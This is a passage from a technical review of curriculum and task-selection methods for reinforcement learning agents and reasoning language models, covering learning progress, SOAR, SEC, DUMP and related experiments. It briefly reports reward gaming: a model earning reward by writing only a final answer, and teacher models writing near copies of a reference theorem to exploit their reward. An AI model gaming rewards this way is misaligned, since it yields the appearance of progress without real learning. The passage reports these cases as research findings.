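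Estimating the effects on future learning takes even more computation. To compare two complete curricula, researchers have to train the agent under each one, and results vary from run to run. Both problems also hinder methods that train a teacher program by rewarding it for its student's progress.

### Adding knowledge about prerequisites

A less demanding approach is to use what people know about how the tasks are related. Clement, Lopes and colleagues did this in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013), with a program that chooses arithmetic exercises for children. They explicitly assume that activities with high estimated progress should come up more often, and cite Lopes and Oudeyer's analysis in support.

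The ZPDES algorithm measures progress much as Baranes and Oudeyer's robots did, by comparing the newer half of a child's recent answers with the older half. A bandit then uses these progress scores to choose the next activity.

An expert also specifies which activities the program may offer as the child advances. Clement and colleagues added this restriction because trying every activity would take too long and could make a child jump between exercises that are far too easy and far too hard. They tested their methods with 400 children aged seven and eight who were learning to break up numbers by paying with coins and notes. The results were comparable to those from an expert-designed teaching sequence, and sometimes better. The researchers didn't include a group with random exercises, partly because teachers would not have accepted it, so the trial doesn't show how much the progress scores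 contributed beyond the expert's restrictions.

Pappalardo and colleagues get this kind of knowledge from a language model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Before training, they give it a description of the game Craftax, the 256 goals and the learning agent, and ask it two sets of questions.

One set concerns which goals help with others. The model draws a link from goal s to goal t if it predicts that getting better at s would improve performance on t or make later practice on t more productive. It evaluates every pair five times, with the goals in a different order each time. If it draws a link in four of the five rounds, the link has a strength of 0.8.

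The curriculum uses these links to calculate each goal's downstream potential, an estimate of how much progress on that goal could help with others:

D(m) = Σ w(t) × strength of the strongest path from m to t

The sum covers goals that the agent solves less than 90% of the time. A path can have one or two links, and its strength is the product of the link strengths, multiplied by 0.3 for each link. Suppose the only important goal is an iron pickaxe. If the stone pickaxe has a link of strength 1 to the iron pickaxe, its potential is 0.3. If the wooden pickaxe has a link of strength 1 to the stone pickaxe and one of strength 0.2 to the iron pickaxe, its direct path has a strength of 0.06 and its path through the stone pickaxe has a strength of 0.09. Its potential is the larger of the two, 0.09.

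The curriculum then combines potential with measured progress. After rescaling importance and potential to comparable sizes, the score is:

score(m) = √|estimated LP(m)| × [w(m) + D(m)]

Multiplying by progress makes sense if a goal can help with others only while the agent is learning from it. But a goal with no measured progress scores zero, however useful it would be, so Task B would still score zero during its first three units. The links also represent only helpful effects, so the score can't account for practice that causes forgetting.

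The other set of questions addresses goals the agent hardly ever achieves. For each goal, the language model either judges that an untrained agent could start learning it directly or names up to three other goals that the agent should be able to achieve first. The curriculum turns the answers into a feasibility estimate:

f(m) = share of "learnable from scratch" answers + Σ E(s, m) × p̂(s)

E(s, m) is the weight that goal s gets in the answers as evidence that the agent is ready for m. The share and the weights add up to 1. If all five answers for "hold 64 wood" name only "hold 32 wood", and the agent succeeds at "hold 32 wood" 40% of the time, the feasibility of "hold 64 wood" is 0.4. This feasibility rises as the agent gets better at collecting 32 pieces, even if it has never collected 64.

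The curriculum allocates 80% of practice by the progress-based score, 10% by feasibility, and the last 10% evenly. Feasibility applies only to goals with an estimated success rate of at most 5%, and the curriculum also weights it by importance and potential. Creating both sets of judgements takes 480 language model queries and no rollouts.

### Learning one difficult goal

Pappalardo and colleagues first tested this method on individual target goals. The agent could practise any of the 256 goals, but only success on the target counted. They trained five agents per method for about 1.5 billion steps and tested each on the target 128 times.

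| Target | Absolute progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the Dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, both methods ended with similar success rates, but the agents trained with the language model's judgements reached 50% success sooner in all five pairs of runs. Agents that practised only the target ended training with a success rate of zero on all four targets.

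Most of the benefit came from downstream potential. No method without it had any success on the wood or furnace targets by the end of training. Adding feasibility often made agents improve sooner, but it delayed progress on the furnace and didn't consistently raise final success.

In the best run on the target of 64 pieces of wood, the agent first practised collecting smaller amounts. As it became reliable at those, the curriculum shifted practice towards the target. A curriculum that used feasibility but not downstream potential also increased practice on the target once the agent had learned to collect 32 pieces, but the agent never collected 64.

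The size of the improvement is uncertain. Success on the Dungeon target had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points across the five runs. Changing the maximum path length or the weight on downstream potential gave average success rates from 16% to 54%, although every version did better than progress alone. The researchers tuned the shared settings on the plain progress curriculum and did not tune the settings for the new components, which makes it less likely that they adjusted the method to suit these targets.

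However, the choice of targets favours the new method. The researchers picked candidates that seemed difficult but learnable, trained one agent per method on each, using five methods, and kept only the targets on which at least one method had some success by the end. This excluded "see an orc soldier" and "obtain a stone sword or better". The wood and furnace targets must have stayed in the test because a version with downstream potential succeeded on them, since no method without it did. The initial runs are also among the five runs in the results. The average improvement on a random selection of difficult goals would probably be smaller.

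### Was plain progress at a disadvantage?

The comparison with absolute learning progress is less fair than it looks, because the plain curriculum multiplies each goal's progress by its importance. When only the target matters, the other 255 goals have zero importance, so they score zero even if the agent is improving at them rapidly. Until the agent makes measurable progress on the target, this curriculum samples from all the goals at random, apart from the four draws out of 64 that every mixed curriculum reserves for the target. Once it detects progress on the target, it spends the whole 80% share on the target.

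Its scores of 2%, 0% and 0% are therefore weak evidence of how well learning progress chooses preparatory tasks, because it wasn't choosing among them. An appendix to the paper reports a better test, in which the target has half the total importance and the other 255 goals share the rest equally. Until the target starts to improve, this setup is an ordinary progress-based curriculum over the other goals.

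With this change, agents learned to defeat skeletons faster than with the original baseline, but still more slowly than with the full method. They reached the Dungeon less often and still never succeeded at the wood or furnace targets. So the disadvantage explains part of the difference on the skeleton target but not the failures on wood and furnace. Choosing goals by ordinary learning progress spreads practice over whichever goals are improving, and few of those may help with a particular target.

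Pappalardo and colleagues also tested whether the language model's links between goals had to be correct. They randomly reassigned the goals in the network, which kept the number and strength of the links but removed their meaning. The feasibility judgements stayed the same. This version lost some, but not all, of the benefit of downstream potential, which the researchers take as a sign that the method tolerates some errors.

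They also found that some useful links had survived by chance in the shuffled networks from successful runs. In the Dungeon runs, approaching the ladder still had high potential, as did obtaining a wooden pickaxe in the furnace runs. Another possible reason for the success is that even a meaningless network gives some preparatory goals a score above zero, so the curriculum can again use progress to choose among them. Testing an ordinary progress curriculum with as many active goals as the shuffled network would help separate these explanations.

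### Learning all the goals

When all 256 goals were equally important, the plain progress curriculum no longer had this disadvantage, and the language model's judgements helped much less. Agents limited to basic actions learned slightly faster at first with the judgements, but ended with about the same average success as without them. About 94% of the goals achieved with either method were also achieved with the other. Absolute progress alone also beat uniform sampling and the success-rate band in this setting.

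The judgements made a larger difference for agents that could reuse what they had learned. These agents could temporarily switch to another goal if they already achieved that goal at least a third of the time. For instance, an agent that had to place a furnace could spend 32 steps acting as though its goal were to obtain stone.

| Result for agents that reuse skills | Absolute progress alone | With the language model's judgements |
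|---|---|---|
| Average success over all goals | 25.5% | 31.3% |
| Goals achieved at least once in testing | 31.6% | 41.3% |

The second row corresponds to about 81 and 106 goals. An agent that can use learned skills as actions can apply each one in many later tasks, which may be why it helps to consider more than the immediate gain. Agents limited to basic actions benefit from earlier learning only through changes to their shared network, and uniform weights already reward progress on most useful preparatory goals.

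## Problems the agent has never solved

An agent that has failed every attempt at a task has no measured progress on it, so a progress-based curriculum has no basis for selecting the task. Selecting it anyway usually achieves nothing, because GRPO can't learn from a group of answers that are all wrong. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a training run in which the model could not do the task at all and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

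Exploration bonuses and a language model's feasibility estimates can help an agent start learning tasks it has never solved. Other methods add easier tasks, give credit for partly correct attempts, or train a second model to write practice problems.

### Unsolved or rarely solved

Some zero-success tasks are beyond the agent, while others are tasks it solves very rarely. If the success probability is p, the chance that n rollouts include at least one success is:

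1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Success probability | 8 rollouts | 32 rollouts | 128 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 28% | 72% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 12% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1.3% |

With eight rollouts per visit, a language model that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each rollout gets a reward signal from it about once in 13 visits. If the chance is 0.1%, it gets one about once in 125 visits. In Chakma and colleagues' runs, the model visited each problem about seven times. With a 0.1% chance per rollout, a model would have a 95% chance of finishing such a run without ever solving the problem.

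Large improvements can also go unnoticed. Suppose a model's success probability rises tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01. If a curriculum measures it with eight rollouts before the improvement and eight after, there is a 92% chance that all 16 fail, which makes measured progress zero.

To find how high p could be after 128 failures, we can ask which value would produce such a run of failures only 5% of the time:

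(1 − p)¹²⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.023

The 95% upper bound on the success probability is therefore about 2.3%, compared with 31% after eight failures. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) calls a problem "N-unsolvable" if N attempts all fail, which at least makes the number of attempts explicit. A model with 1.7 billion parameters failed all 64 attempts at 147 of 2,000 competition mathematics problems, but 64 failures are compatible with a success probability of up to 4.6%.

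Eight failed attempts may not mean that a model can't solve a problem. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from, and found 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The starting model had finished eight answers to each problem and got them all wrong. Only 3.5% of these cases held up when Yang drew more samples or read the answers.

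A limit on answer length can also make a problem look harder than it is. Yang examined problems where trained models had done better than the starting models under a limit of about 4,000 tokens (word fragments). Under that limit, the trained models had a success rate of 68% and the starting models 44%. When Yang raised the limit to about 64,000 tokens, the starting models' success rate rose to 80%.

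### Starting from zero reward

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested several remedies on a puzzle of adjustable difficulty. The model reads a list of connections that form a star of several branches around a central node, and must give the path from the centre to the end of a given branch. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters never solved the version with ten branches of ten nodes.

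Ordinary reinforcement learning failed on this version, as expected. So did three methods meant to make better use of rare rewards:

- **VinePPO** improves credit assignment, the problem of working out which steps in an answer led to success. It generates several continuations from before and after each step and compares how many succeed.
- **Rewarding Progress** gives denser rewards. It also scores individual steps, but a second model, the prover, writes the continuations.
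- **Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning** encourages diverse answers by training the model to succeed at least once in N attempts.

All four methods worked on stars with three branches of three nodes, which the model solved about 20% of the time before training. On the hard version, the first two remedies failed for the same reason that learning progress does. They reward a step for changing the estimated chance of success, which stays at zero when every continuation fails.

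Prakash and Buvanesh then gave Rewarding Progress stronger provers, which solved the hard puzzles about 65% and 85% of the time. At least half of the steps now earned a non-zero reward, but the trained model still solved nothing and often repeated the same characters until it ran out of space. They suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model for their continuations to be a useful guide. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning also led to repetition, because it produces very large updates when failure is almost certain.

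Adding easier puzzles worked without changing the training algorithm. Each mixture in the table had equal shares of the hard puzzles and each easier kind.

| Easier puzzles in the mixture | Did the model learn the hard puzzles? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| 2 branches of 5 nodes | No |
| 5 branches of 2 nodes | No |
| 5 branches of 5 nodes | Yes |
| All three kinds | Yes |

In the two unsuccessful mixtures, the model learned habits that don't carry over to the hard problems. When the easy problems had only two branches, it learned to explore two and then answer. When their branches were very short, it learned to look up a single connection and never had to follow a path and turn back. In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the mixture and none of the hard half.

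A model trained only on the medium puzzles (five branches of five nodes) solved about 65% of the hard puzzles, up from zero. A curriculum that measured progress only on the tasks it selected would have missed this improvement.

Prakash and Buvanesh recommend training on tasks of every available difficulty, since it is hard to know in advance which difficulty will help. Their evidence comes from one small model and one kind of puzzle. The approach also requires some easier tasks that the model can already solve occasionally.

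### Curricula that form by themselves

The successful mixtures had no schedule and no rule for choosing puzzles. Huang and colleagues, who found the same kind of easy-to-hard progression in multiplication, offer a theory of when it happens. In their model, a problem of length L requires L correct steps in a row. If Δ is roughly the model's reliability on one step, then:

success probability ≈ Δᴸ

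training signal ∝ Δᴸ × (1 − Δ)

A long problem gives almost no signal until the model is fairly reliable at each step, while the signal from a short problem shrinks as the model gets close to solving it every time. The table shows the probability of success, assuming that per-step reliability is the same for problems of every length.

| Reliability per step | 5 steps | 15 steps | 35 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
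| 0.5 | 3% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 3.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 21% | 2.5% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 86% | 70% |

When the model solves a third of the five-step problems, about a quarter of its groups of eight answers to a 15-step problem will contain a success. Training on the 15-step problems therefore starts while the five-step problems still provide a strong signal. For a 35-step problem, only about one group in 300 will contain a success. The true gap is wider than the one in the table, because in Huang and colleagues' model each step is also harder in a longer problem.

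To test the theory, they trained a small network on mixtures of problem lengths. With lengths of 5, 15 and 45, the network progressed efficiently from the shorter problems to the longer ones. With lengths of 5 and 35, its success rate on the length-35 problems stayed near zero throughout training.

These results are a serious objection to explicit curricula. If an agent trained on a uniform mixture progresses from easy tasks to hard ones without help, a system for measuring progress adds noise and complexity and can at best save rollouts. The objection is strongest when the task set includes many small steps in difficulty and the harder tasks use the same skills as the easier ones. It is weaker when the agent can't learn most of the tasks, as in Little-Zoo, where uniform sampling did worse than MAGELLAN.

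Training with uniform sampling can stall when there is a large gap in difficulty between tasks, but a progress-based curriculum may do no better. When the agent has almost mastered the easier tasks and has not begun to solve the next ones, measured progress is close to zero on both. In Huang and colleagues' model, further practice on the short problems eventually ends such a plateau, so a curriculum that dropped them for lack of progress would prolong the plateau.

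The theory covers only problems that differ in length. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that hard problems may also require rare skills that easier ones never use, in which case practising the easier ones might not help.

### Partial credit as a warm-up

Partial credit can help an agent learn to solve problems it has never solved, without adding any tasks. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tried this with programming puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which a program sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. They wrote the puzzles in a language they invented, so the model could not have seen solutions. In one family of puzzles, the program had to accept any tape that contained a certain sequence of colours. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts at each.

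GRPO made no progress when only fully correct programs earned a reward. The researchers then rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. An incorrect program that passes six of ten tests earns 0.6 and one that passes three earns 0.3, so the model can learn from the difference. This reward stopped rising after about 100 steps, with fewer than 1% of programs fully correct.

At that point they switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to nearly 100%. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a 0.1% success rate would have produced at least one success in about half of the steps. The warm-up only had to make successes common enough for ordinary training to learn from them.

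VinePPO also assigns credit within an answer, but it calculates that credit from final successes. Test cases, by contrast, provide information even when no program is fully correct. They could also give a curriculum a measure of competence that changes before the first success, just as the distance between a robot's hand and its target does.

Partial scores can rise without the agent getting closer to a solution. In Manufactoria puzzles, for example, a program that rejects every tape passes every test where the right answer is "reject". On a harder family of these puzzles, the share of tests passed rose a little and then stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution.

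Partial credit also requires tasks with many separate checks. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal, rewards the number of checks passed because complete successes were too rare. This was possible because the developers had written checks for individual requirements when they created the tasks. A mathematics problem with a single final answer has no such checks.

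Sun and colleagues also tried replacing the warm-up with easier puzzles. They trained the model on basic puzzles and then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty. The model mastered the target family almost completely after practising puzzles that involved recognising patterns of colours. It stayed at a low success rate on the target when the intermediate puzzles instead required treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. A curriculum based on difficulty alone would not have favoured the first family.

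If there are no suitable easier problems and no partial credit, a stronger model can provide some solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) had a model attempt each problem up to 256 times and sorted the problems by when it first succeeded. They then chose ten problems that the model solved only after many attempts and ten that it never solved. They trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions to these 20 and continued with GRPO. After three rounds, the share of test problems solved at least once in 256 attempts was on average 10.3 percentage points higher than with ordinary RLVR. That comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the teacher's solutions and how much from the choice of training problems.

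### A model that writes its own practice problems

*Teaching Models to Teach Themselves* (Sundaram, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents SOAR, a method that uses neither outside solutions nor existing easier problems. It starts with two copies of the same language model. One copy, the teacher, writes questions with answers, and the other, the student, trains on them. The teacher is rewarded for how much the student improves on real problems that the original model had failed 128 times out of 128, though the teacher never sees those problems.

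SOAR has two training loops, one inside the other. Each round of the outer loop trains the teacher:

1. The teacher writes 256 questions with answers, which the system divides into four sets of 64.
2. The inner loop trains the student. For each set, four separate copies of the current student train for ten updates, earning reward when they match the teacher's answers.
3. Each trained copy makes one attempt at each of 64 hard problems.
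4. The set's reward is the average improvement of its four copies:

   reward = accuracy after training − accuracy before training

5. The teacher's update makes it more likely to write questions like those in the sets that did better than the others. The system then discards the trained students.

If the average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, the system uses one of the students trained on the best set as the new starting point and saves that set's 64 questions. The teacher must then find questions that help the improved student. Training lasted up to 200 rounds, and the starting point changed at most four times.

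One extra correct answer out of 64 is worth about 0.016, so the threshold of 0.01 is less than one extra answer per student. *GASP* (2026), which describes a related method for programming, notes that such rewards can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard. If no student solves more problems than before, all four sets receive zero reward and the teacher gets no signal to learn from. SOAR therefore needs target problems that a student can begin to solve after a little practice.

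### What SOAR achieved

The researchers tested a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on three collections of competition problems. The model failed all 128 attempts at 719 of 5,000 problems from MATH, 1,428 of 4,768 from HARP, and 316 of 674 from OlympiadBench. They split each set of unsolved problems evenly between training and testing. They ran SOAR on the MATH and HARP problems and used OlympiadBench to test whether the resulting questions helped with problems from another source.

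Many of these problems were solvable. When the untrained model made 32 new attempts at each MATH test problem, it solved 7.5% of the problems at least once. Sundaram and colleagues explain this with a calculation that assumes every success probability was equally likely before the first 128 attempts. Under that assumption, after 128 failures on a problem, there is still a 72% chance that the model's probability of solving it within 32 more attempts is at least 8%. The same assumption predicts that the model would solve about 20% of the problems in 32 attempts. It solved far fewer, so most of the problems were probably harder than the assumption implies.

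To test the saved questions, the researchers trained new students on them together with the hard training problems. The table shows the percentage of test problems that students solved at least once in 32 attempts. Where OlympiadBench has two figures, the first is for SOAR runs on MATH and the second is for SOAR runs on HARP.

| Training problems | MATH | HARP | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
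| Hard problems only | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| Hard problems and questions from a teacher with a proxy reward | 14.1 | 9.6 | 9.1 |
| Hard problems and saved SOAR questions | 18.9 | 12.3 | 10.6, 12.0 |
| Hard problems and new questions from the SOAR teacher | 19.1 | 11.2 | 9.0, 11.1 |
| Hard problems and 128 real MATH problems | 21.8 | 11.9 | 14.6 |

On MATH, the saved questions raised the number of test problems solved from about 35 to about 68 out of 360, and the success rate on a single attempt from 0.5% to 1.7%. The students learned more with the saved questions than from the hard problems alone.

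The saved questions came only from runs with more than two promotions, which favours SOAR. The row for new questions is a fairer test, because it covers all four teachers trained on each collection. Its results are similar on MATH and slightly lower on the other two collections.

Another language model rated about 63% of the saved questions as making mathematical sense, but only 33% as having correct answers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that the structure and variety of the questions matter more than correct answers when a model is stuck. The teacher learned to write useful practice questions without getting better at solving the hard problems.

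### The comparison with a proxy reward

The proxy reward in the table is zero if the student's answer never matches the teacher's, and otherwise one minus the success rate. Sundaram and colleagues call this "learnability", but it differs from the learnability score p(1−p). A question that the student gets right once in 32 attempts earns 0.97, while one it gets right half the time earns 0.5. The experiment therefore doesn't show how a teacher rewarded for p(1−p) would have done.

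The proxy teachers' questions had correct answers more often (55%) but were much less varied. By a standard measure of diversity, 128 of their questions contained about 11 distinct ideas, compared with 32 to 35 for the SOAR teachers and 35 for the untrained model. One of the three proxy teachers wrote questions that led to little or no progress on any of the three collections. With so few teachers, that one failure has a large effect on the averages, and on MATH the difference between SOAR and the proxy is smaller than the variation between runs. Still, SOAR's advantage fits its design, since a teacher can't keep earning reward by writing questions that are merely difficult.

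### Progress on a target

SOAR uses learning progress differently from most of the curricula described so far. If a student practises a set of problems X to get better at a target set Z, we can measure two kinds of progress:

progress on practice = average of p(x, after) − p(x, before) over the problems in X

progress on target = average of p(z, after) − p(z, before) over the problems in Z

An ordinary progress-based curriculum uses progress on the tasks being practiced, while SOAR's reward estimates how much that practice improves performance on the hard problems. The star puzzles show that these can differ widely. Models learned the easy puzzles in every mixture, but some mixtures led to no progress on the hard ones. Conversely, SOAR can reward a question even if the student never gets better at that question.

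Pappalardo and colleagues' formula for the full value of practice includes this effect on other tasks, but they considered it too resource-intensive to measure for each of 256 goals. SOAR needs fewer measurements because it gives a single score to each set of 64 questions, but that score doesn't show the teacher which questions in the set were useful. The score also covers only the improvement after ten updates (slightly more after a promotion), so a set of questions that would help only after a hundred updates gets no reward.

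### The cost of measuring it directly

Each SOAR run took 32 GPUs and 48 to 60 hours, or about 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. Training one new student to test the questions took about 96 GPU-hours. Sundaram and colleagues argue that using more computation on the hard problems would not have achieved the same result. Students trained on those problems with four times as many generated answers per problem solved 12.4% of the MATH test problems in 32 attempts, compared with 18.9% for students trained using SOAR's saved questions. But a SOAR run uses 16 to 20 times as much computation as training a student, so the comparison didn't give the two methods equal computation. The table also shows that 128 real MATH problems worked better than SOAR's questions on MATH and OlympiadBench and about as well on HARP. SOAR is therefore mainly of interest when no suitable easier problems are available.

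*CompassPlay* (2026) replaces the inner training runs with an estimate based on gradients. It compares two directions in which the model's parameters could move: one that makes a correct solution to the practice problem more likely, and one that makes known solutions to a set of reference problems more likely. The score is the cosine of the angle between them:

score = cos(gradient on the practice problem, gradient on the reference problems)

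A score near 1 means practising the problem should also help with the reference problems, and a score near 0 means it should make little difference. The model doesn't have to solve any reference problem, because the estimate uses the probability the model assigns to a written solution instead of a success rate. But someone must supply those solutions, and the practice problem must be one the model solves in some attempts but not all.

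The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming tasks that it wrote for itself, using 32 mathematics problems as the reference set. A 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours on average. Their reimplementation of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds and reached lower accuracy, although they ran it only once and for a tenth as many rounds as the original. Compared with a reward based on difficulty, the gradient score raised average accuracy from 56.9% to 58.4% on programming and from 47.7% to 50.4% on mathematics. The model already solved about 41% of the mathematics test problems before training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the estimate works for target problems the model has never solved.

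If the teacher sees the target problems, it can also exploit a reward based on them. When *CompassPlay* used a theorem from the teacher's prompt as the reference, up to 96% of the eligible new theorems were near copies of it. Multiplying the score by a measure of novelty suppressed the copying. Sundaram and colleagues saw similar behaviour in early experiments when they gave the teacher example questions, and removed the examples from its prompt.

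## Task selection when language models are trained to reason

A team that trains a language model to reason usually starts with thousands of problems whose answers a program can check. The model can already solve some of them, and the team has to decide which problems are worth the computation. Published methods mostly take one of four approaches, only two of which measure change over time.

| Approach | What gives a problem or category priority | Does it measure change? |
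|---|---|---|
| Filtering by success rate | The model gets some answers right and others wrong | No |
| Bandit scored by absolute advantage | Answers to the same problem earn different rewards | No |
| Bandit scored by accuracy gain | Accuracy is above its own recent average | Yes |
| Selector trained on estimated improvement | The latest update made right answers more likely | Yes, over one update |

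Papers in this field also use "progress" in other senses. In *From Reasoning Chains to Verifiable Subproblems* (2026), "curriculum progress" is the number of subproblems a model solves in a row from the start of one attempt. If the model gets the first, second and fourth right but the third wrong, its curriculum progress is 2. This describes a single attempt and does not measure whether the model is improving.

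### Filtering by success rate

The best-known filter is dynamic sampling, part of a 2025 variant of GRPO called DAPO. It generates a group of answers to each problem, discards problems whose answers are all right or all wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Every problem in the batch therefore contributes to the update.

The filter acts as a sampling rule. If the model solves a problem with probability p and writes n answers, the chance that the problem passes is:

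1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The filter keeps a problem only if the model's sampled answers include both right and wrong ones. If the model solves the problem with probability p, the chance of this with two answers is 2p(1−p), which is twice the learnability score. With eight answers, the chance is 99% at p = 0.5, 57% at p = 0.1 and 8% at p = 0.01. Larger groups therefore make the filter treat a wide range of difficulties almost equally. The filter also ignores whether the model is improving, so a problem that the model keeps solving half the time passes almost every time with eight answers.

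Filtering also uses extra computation, which is Chen and colleagues' main objection to it. If only 40% of problems get both right and wrong answers, the model has to answer 640 problems to fill a batch of 256.

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* tested a fixed version of this idea on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers sorted problems by how often the model solved them in eight attempts before training, then trained on each group separately. Medium-difficulty problems helped most, and those the model never solved in these attempts helped least. Training on the easy and medium problems together worked better than training on the full set, even though eight attempts are too few to label many problems reliably.

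They also trained the model on one problem at a time, using ten from each difficulty level. Easy and medium problems usually preserved or improved accuracy on other problems. Some hard ones improved it, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes below the untrained model's level. In one case the model earned the reward for a geometry problem by writing only the final answer, 40, with no reasoning. A filter that accepts any mixed group will accept lucky guesses like this one. Measuring learning progress wouldn't fix this, because success on the practised problem rises even as the model gets worse at others.

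Some systems create problems of suitable difficulty instead of filtering an existing set. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) trains models to use software tools in an environment simulated by another language model, and adjusts the tasks to keep them moderately difficult for the current policy. *STP* (2025) trains one model to prove theorems and another to write new statements for it to prove. The writer learns from statements that the prover rarely proves. STP therefore selects statements by difficulty, whereas SOAR rewards its problem-writer for measured improvement on a set of hard problems.

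### Self-Evolving Curriculum

Chen and colleagues' Self-Evolving Curriculum (SEC) avoids discarding answers by choosing among categories of problems before the model answers anything. It works as follows:

1. Someone divides the problems into categories, such as difficulty levels, and every category starts with a score of 0.
2. For each place in the batch, SEC draws a category with a Boltzmann rule, which favours high scores, and then picks a random problem from that category.
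3. The model answers the problems, and GRPO calculates the advantages and updates the model.
4. For each category in the batch, SEC averages the absolute advantages of the answers.
5. It moves the category's score part of the way towards this average and starts the next batch.

With right-or-wrong rewards, the absolute advantage measures how close the model's success rate on a problem is to 50%. SEC can still move from easy problems to hard ones without measuring how success rates change. Suppose the model solves 90% of easy problems, 50% of medium ones and 10% of hard ones, and that problems within a level are equally difficult. The levels then score 0.6, 1 and 0.6. With a temperature of 0.2, SEC draws 79% of the batch from the medium level. If the success rates rise to 99%, 90% and 50%, the scores become 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and SEC draws 87% of the batch from the hard level.

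SEC also gives a score of 0 to a category in which half the problems are mastered and half are impossible, rather than treating it as ideal for learning. This is because GRPO compares each answer only with other answers to the same problem.

However, the score can reflect formatting as well as correct reasoning. In the puzzle experiments, a wrong answer earned 0.1 if it was in the required format and 0 if it wasn't. If eight answers are all wrong but four have the right format, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1 and −1, the same as when four answers are right and four earn nothing. Early in training, SEC may therefore favour a category where the model is only learning the format.

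Chen and colleagues tested SEC on Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using puzzles and mathematics problems. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Zebra puzzles require working out who has what from a list of clues, and ARC-1D puzzles require finding the rule behind a pattern. For each kind of puzzle, the researchers trained on the three easiest levels and kept the hardest for testing. For mathematics, they trained on the MATH dataset and tested on three sets of competition problems. "Ordered" in the table means a fixed progression from easy to hard.

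| Test | 3B, random | 3B, ordered | 3B, SEC | 7B, random | 7B, ordered | 7B, SEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, hardest level | 0.479 | 0.321 | 0.542 | 0.566 | 0.442 | 0.555 |
| Zebra, hardest level | 0.285 | 0.329 | 0.345 | 0.321 | 0.311 | 0.355 |
| ARC-1D, hardest level | 0.313 | 0.363 | 0.381 | 0.436 | 0.428 | 0.418 |
| MATH500 | 0.668 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.774 | 0.759 | 0.761 |
| AMC 2022–23 | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.351 | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.511 |
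| AIME 2024 | 0.075 | 0.054 | 0.100 | 0.138 | 0.150 | 0.175 |

The smaller model did better with SEC than with random order on the hardest level of all three puzzles. The larger model did slightly worse with SEC on two of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can already learn from the harder problems and so needs less help from a curriculum. This fits the general rule that choosing tasks can save little when most of them are learnable, though the larger model did gain on Zebra.

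The AIME gains are large in relative terms, but the test has only 30 problems. With eight answers per problem, the smaller model gave 24 correct answers after training with SEC and 18 after training in random order. The larger model gave 42 and 33. Each puzzle test has 200 problems, so the 7B model's gap of 0.011 on Countdown could easily be due to chance.

SEC did better than random order when Chen and colleagues trained the 3B model on all three kinds of puzzle together, with a separate category for each puzzle type and difficulty level. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from 0.254 to 0.312 on Zebra and from 0.251 to 0.327 on ARC-1D, but only from 0.418 to 0.428 on Countdown. These scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show that Countdown accuracy collapsed midway through training with random order but remained stable with SEC.

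SEC also beat random order on Countdown with two other reinforcement learning algorithms. With one of them, PPO, SEC's accuracy on the hardest level was 0.224, compared with 0.159 for random order. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on predefined categories and adds settings that need tuning.

### Adding a bonus for neglected categories

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *DUMP*, use almost the same signal. They average the latest 300 absolute advantages from each source of problems and add a bonus for sources that the model has rarely practised:

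score = mean absolute advantage + √(2 ln(N + 1) / (n + 1))

Here n is the number of samples from this source and N is the number from all sources. After 10,000 samples in total, a source with 1,000 samples gets a bonus of 0.14 and one with 100 gets 0.43. At the default temperature of 0.1, the source with 100 samples is about 18 times as likely to be chosen if their advantages are equal.

The bonus guarantees only a little practice on a source that is too hard. If every attempt there fails, the source's mean absolute advantage is 0. After 10,000 samples in total, the bonus reaches 1 only if fewer than about 18 of them came from that source. Wang and colleagues recognise that a low advantage can mean either that the model has mastered a task or that the task is too hard. They report faster learning and better final results on logic puzzles than with uniform sampling.

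Wang and colleagues call their signal "learnability" and Chen and colleagues call theirs a proxy for "learning gain", but neither signal measures how the model's performance changes over time. Chen and colleagues note that Matiisen and colleagues' earlier teacher did measure improvement in task performance, but they chose absolute advantage partly because repeatedly evaluating the model would take a lot of computation.

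### Scoring categories by accuracy gain

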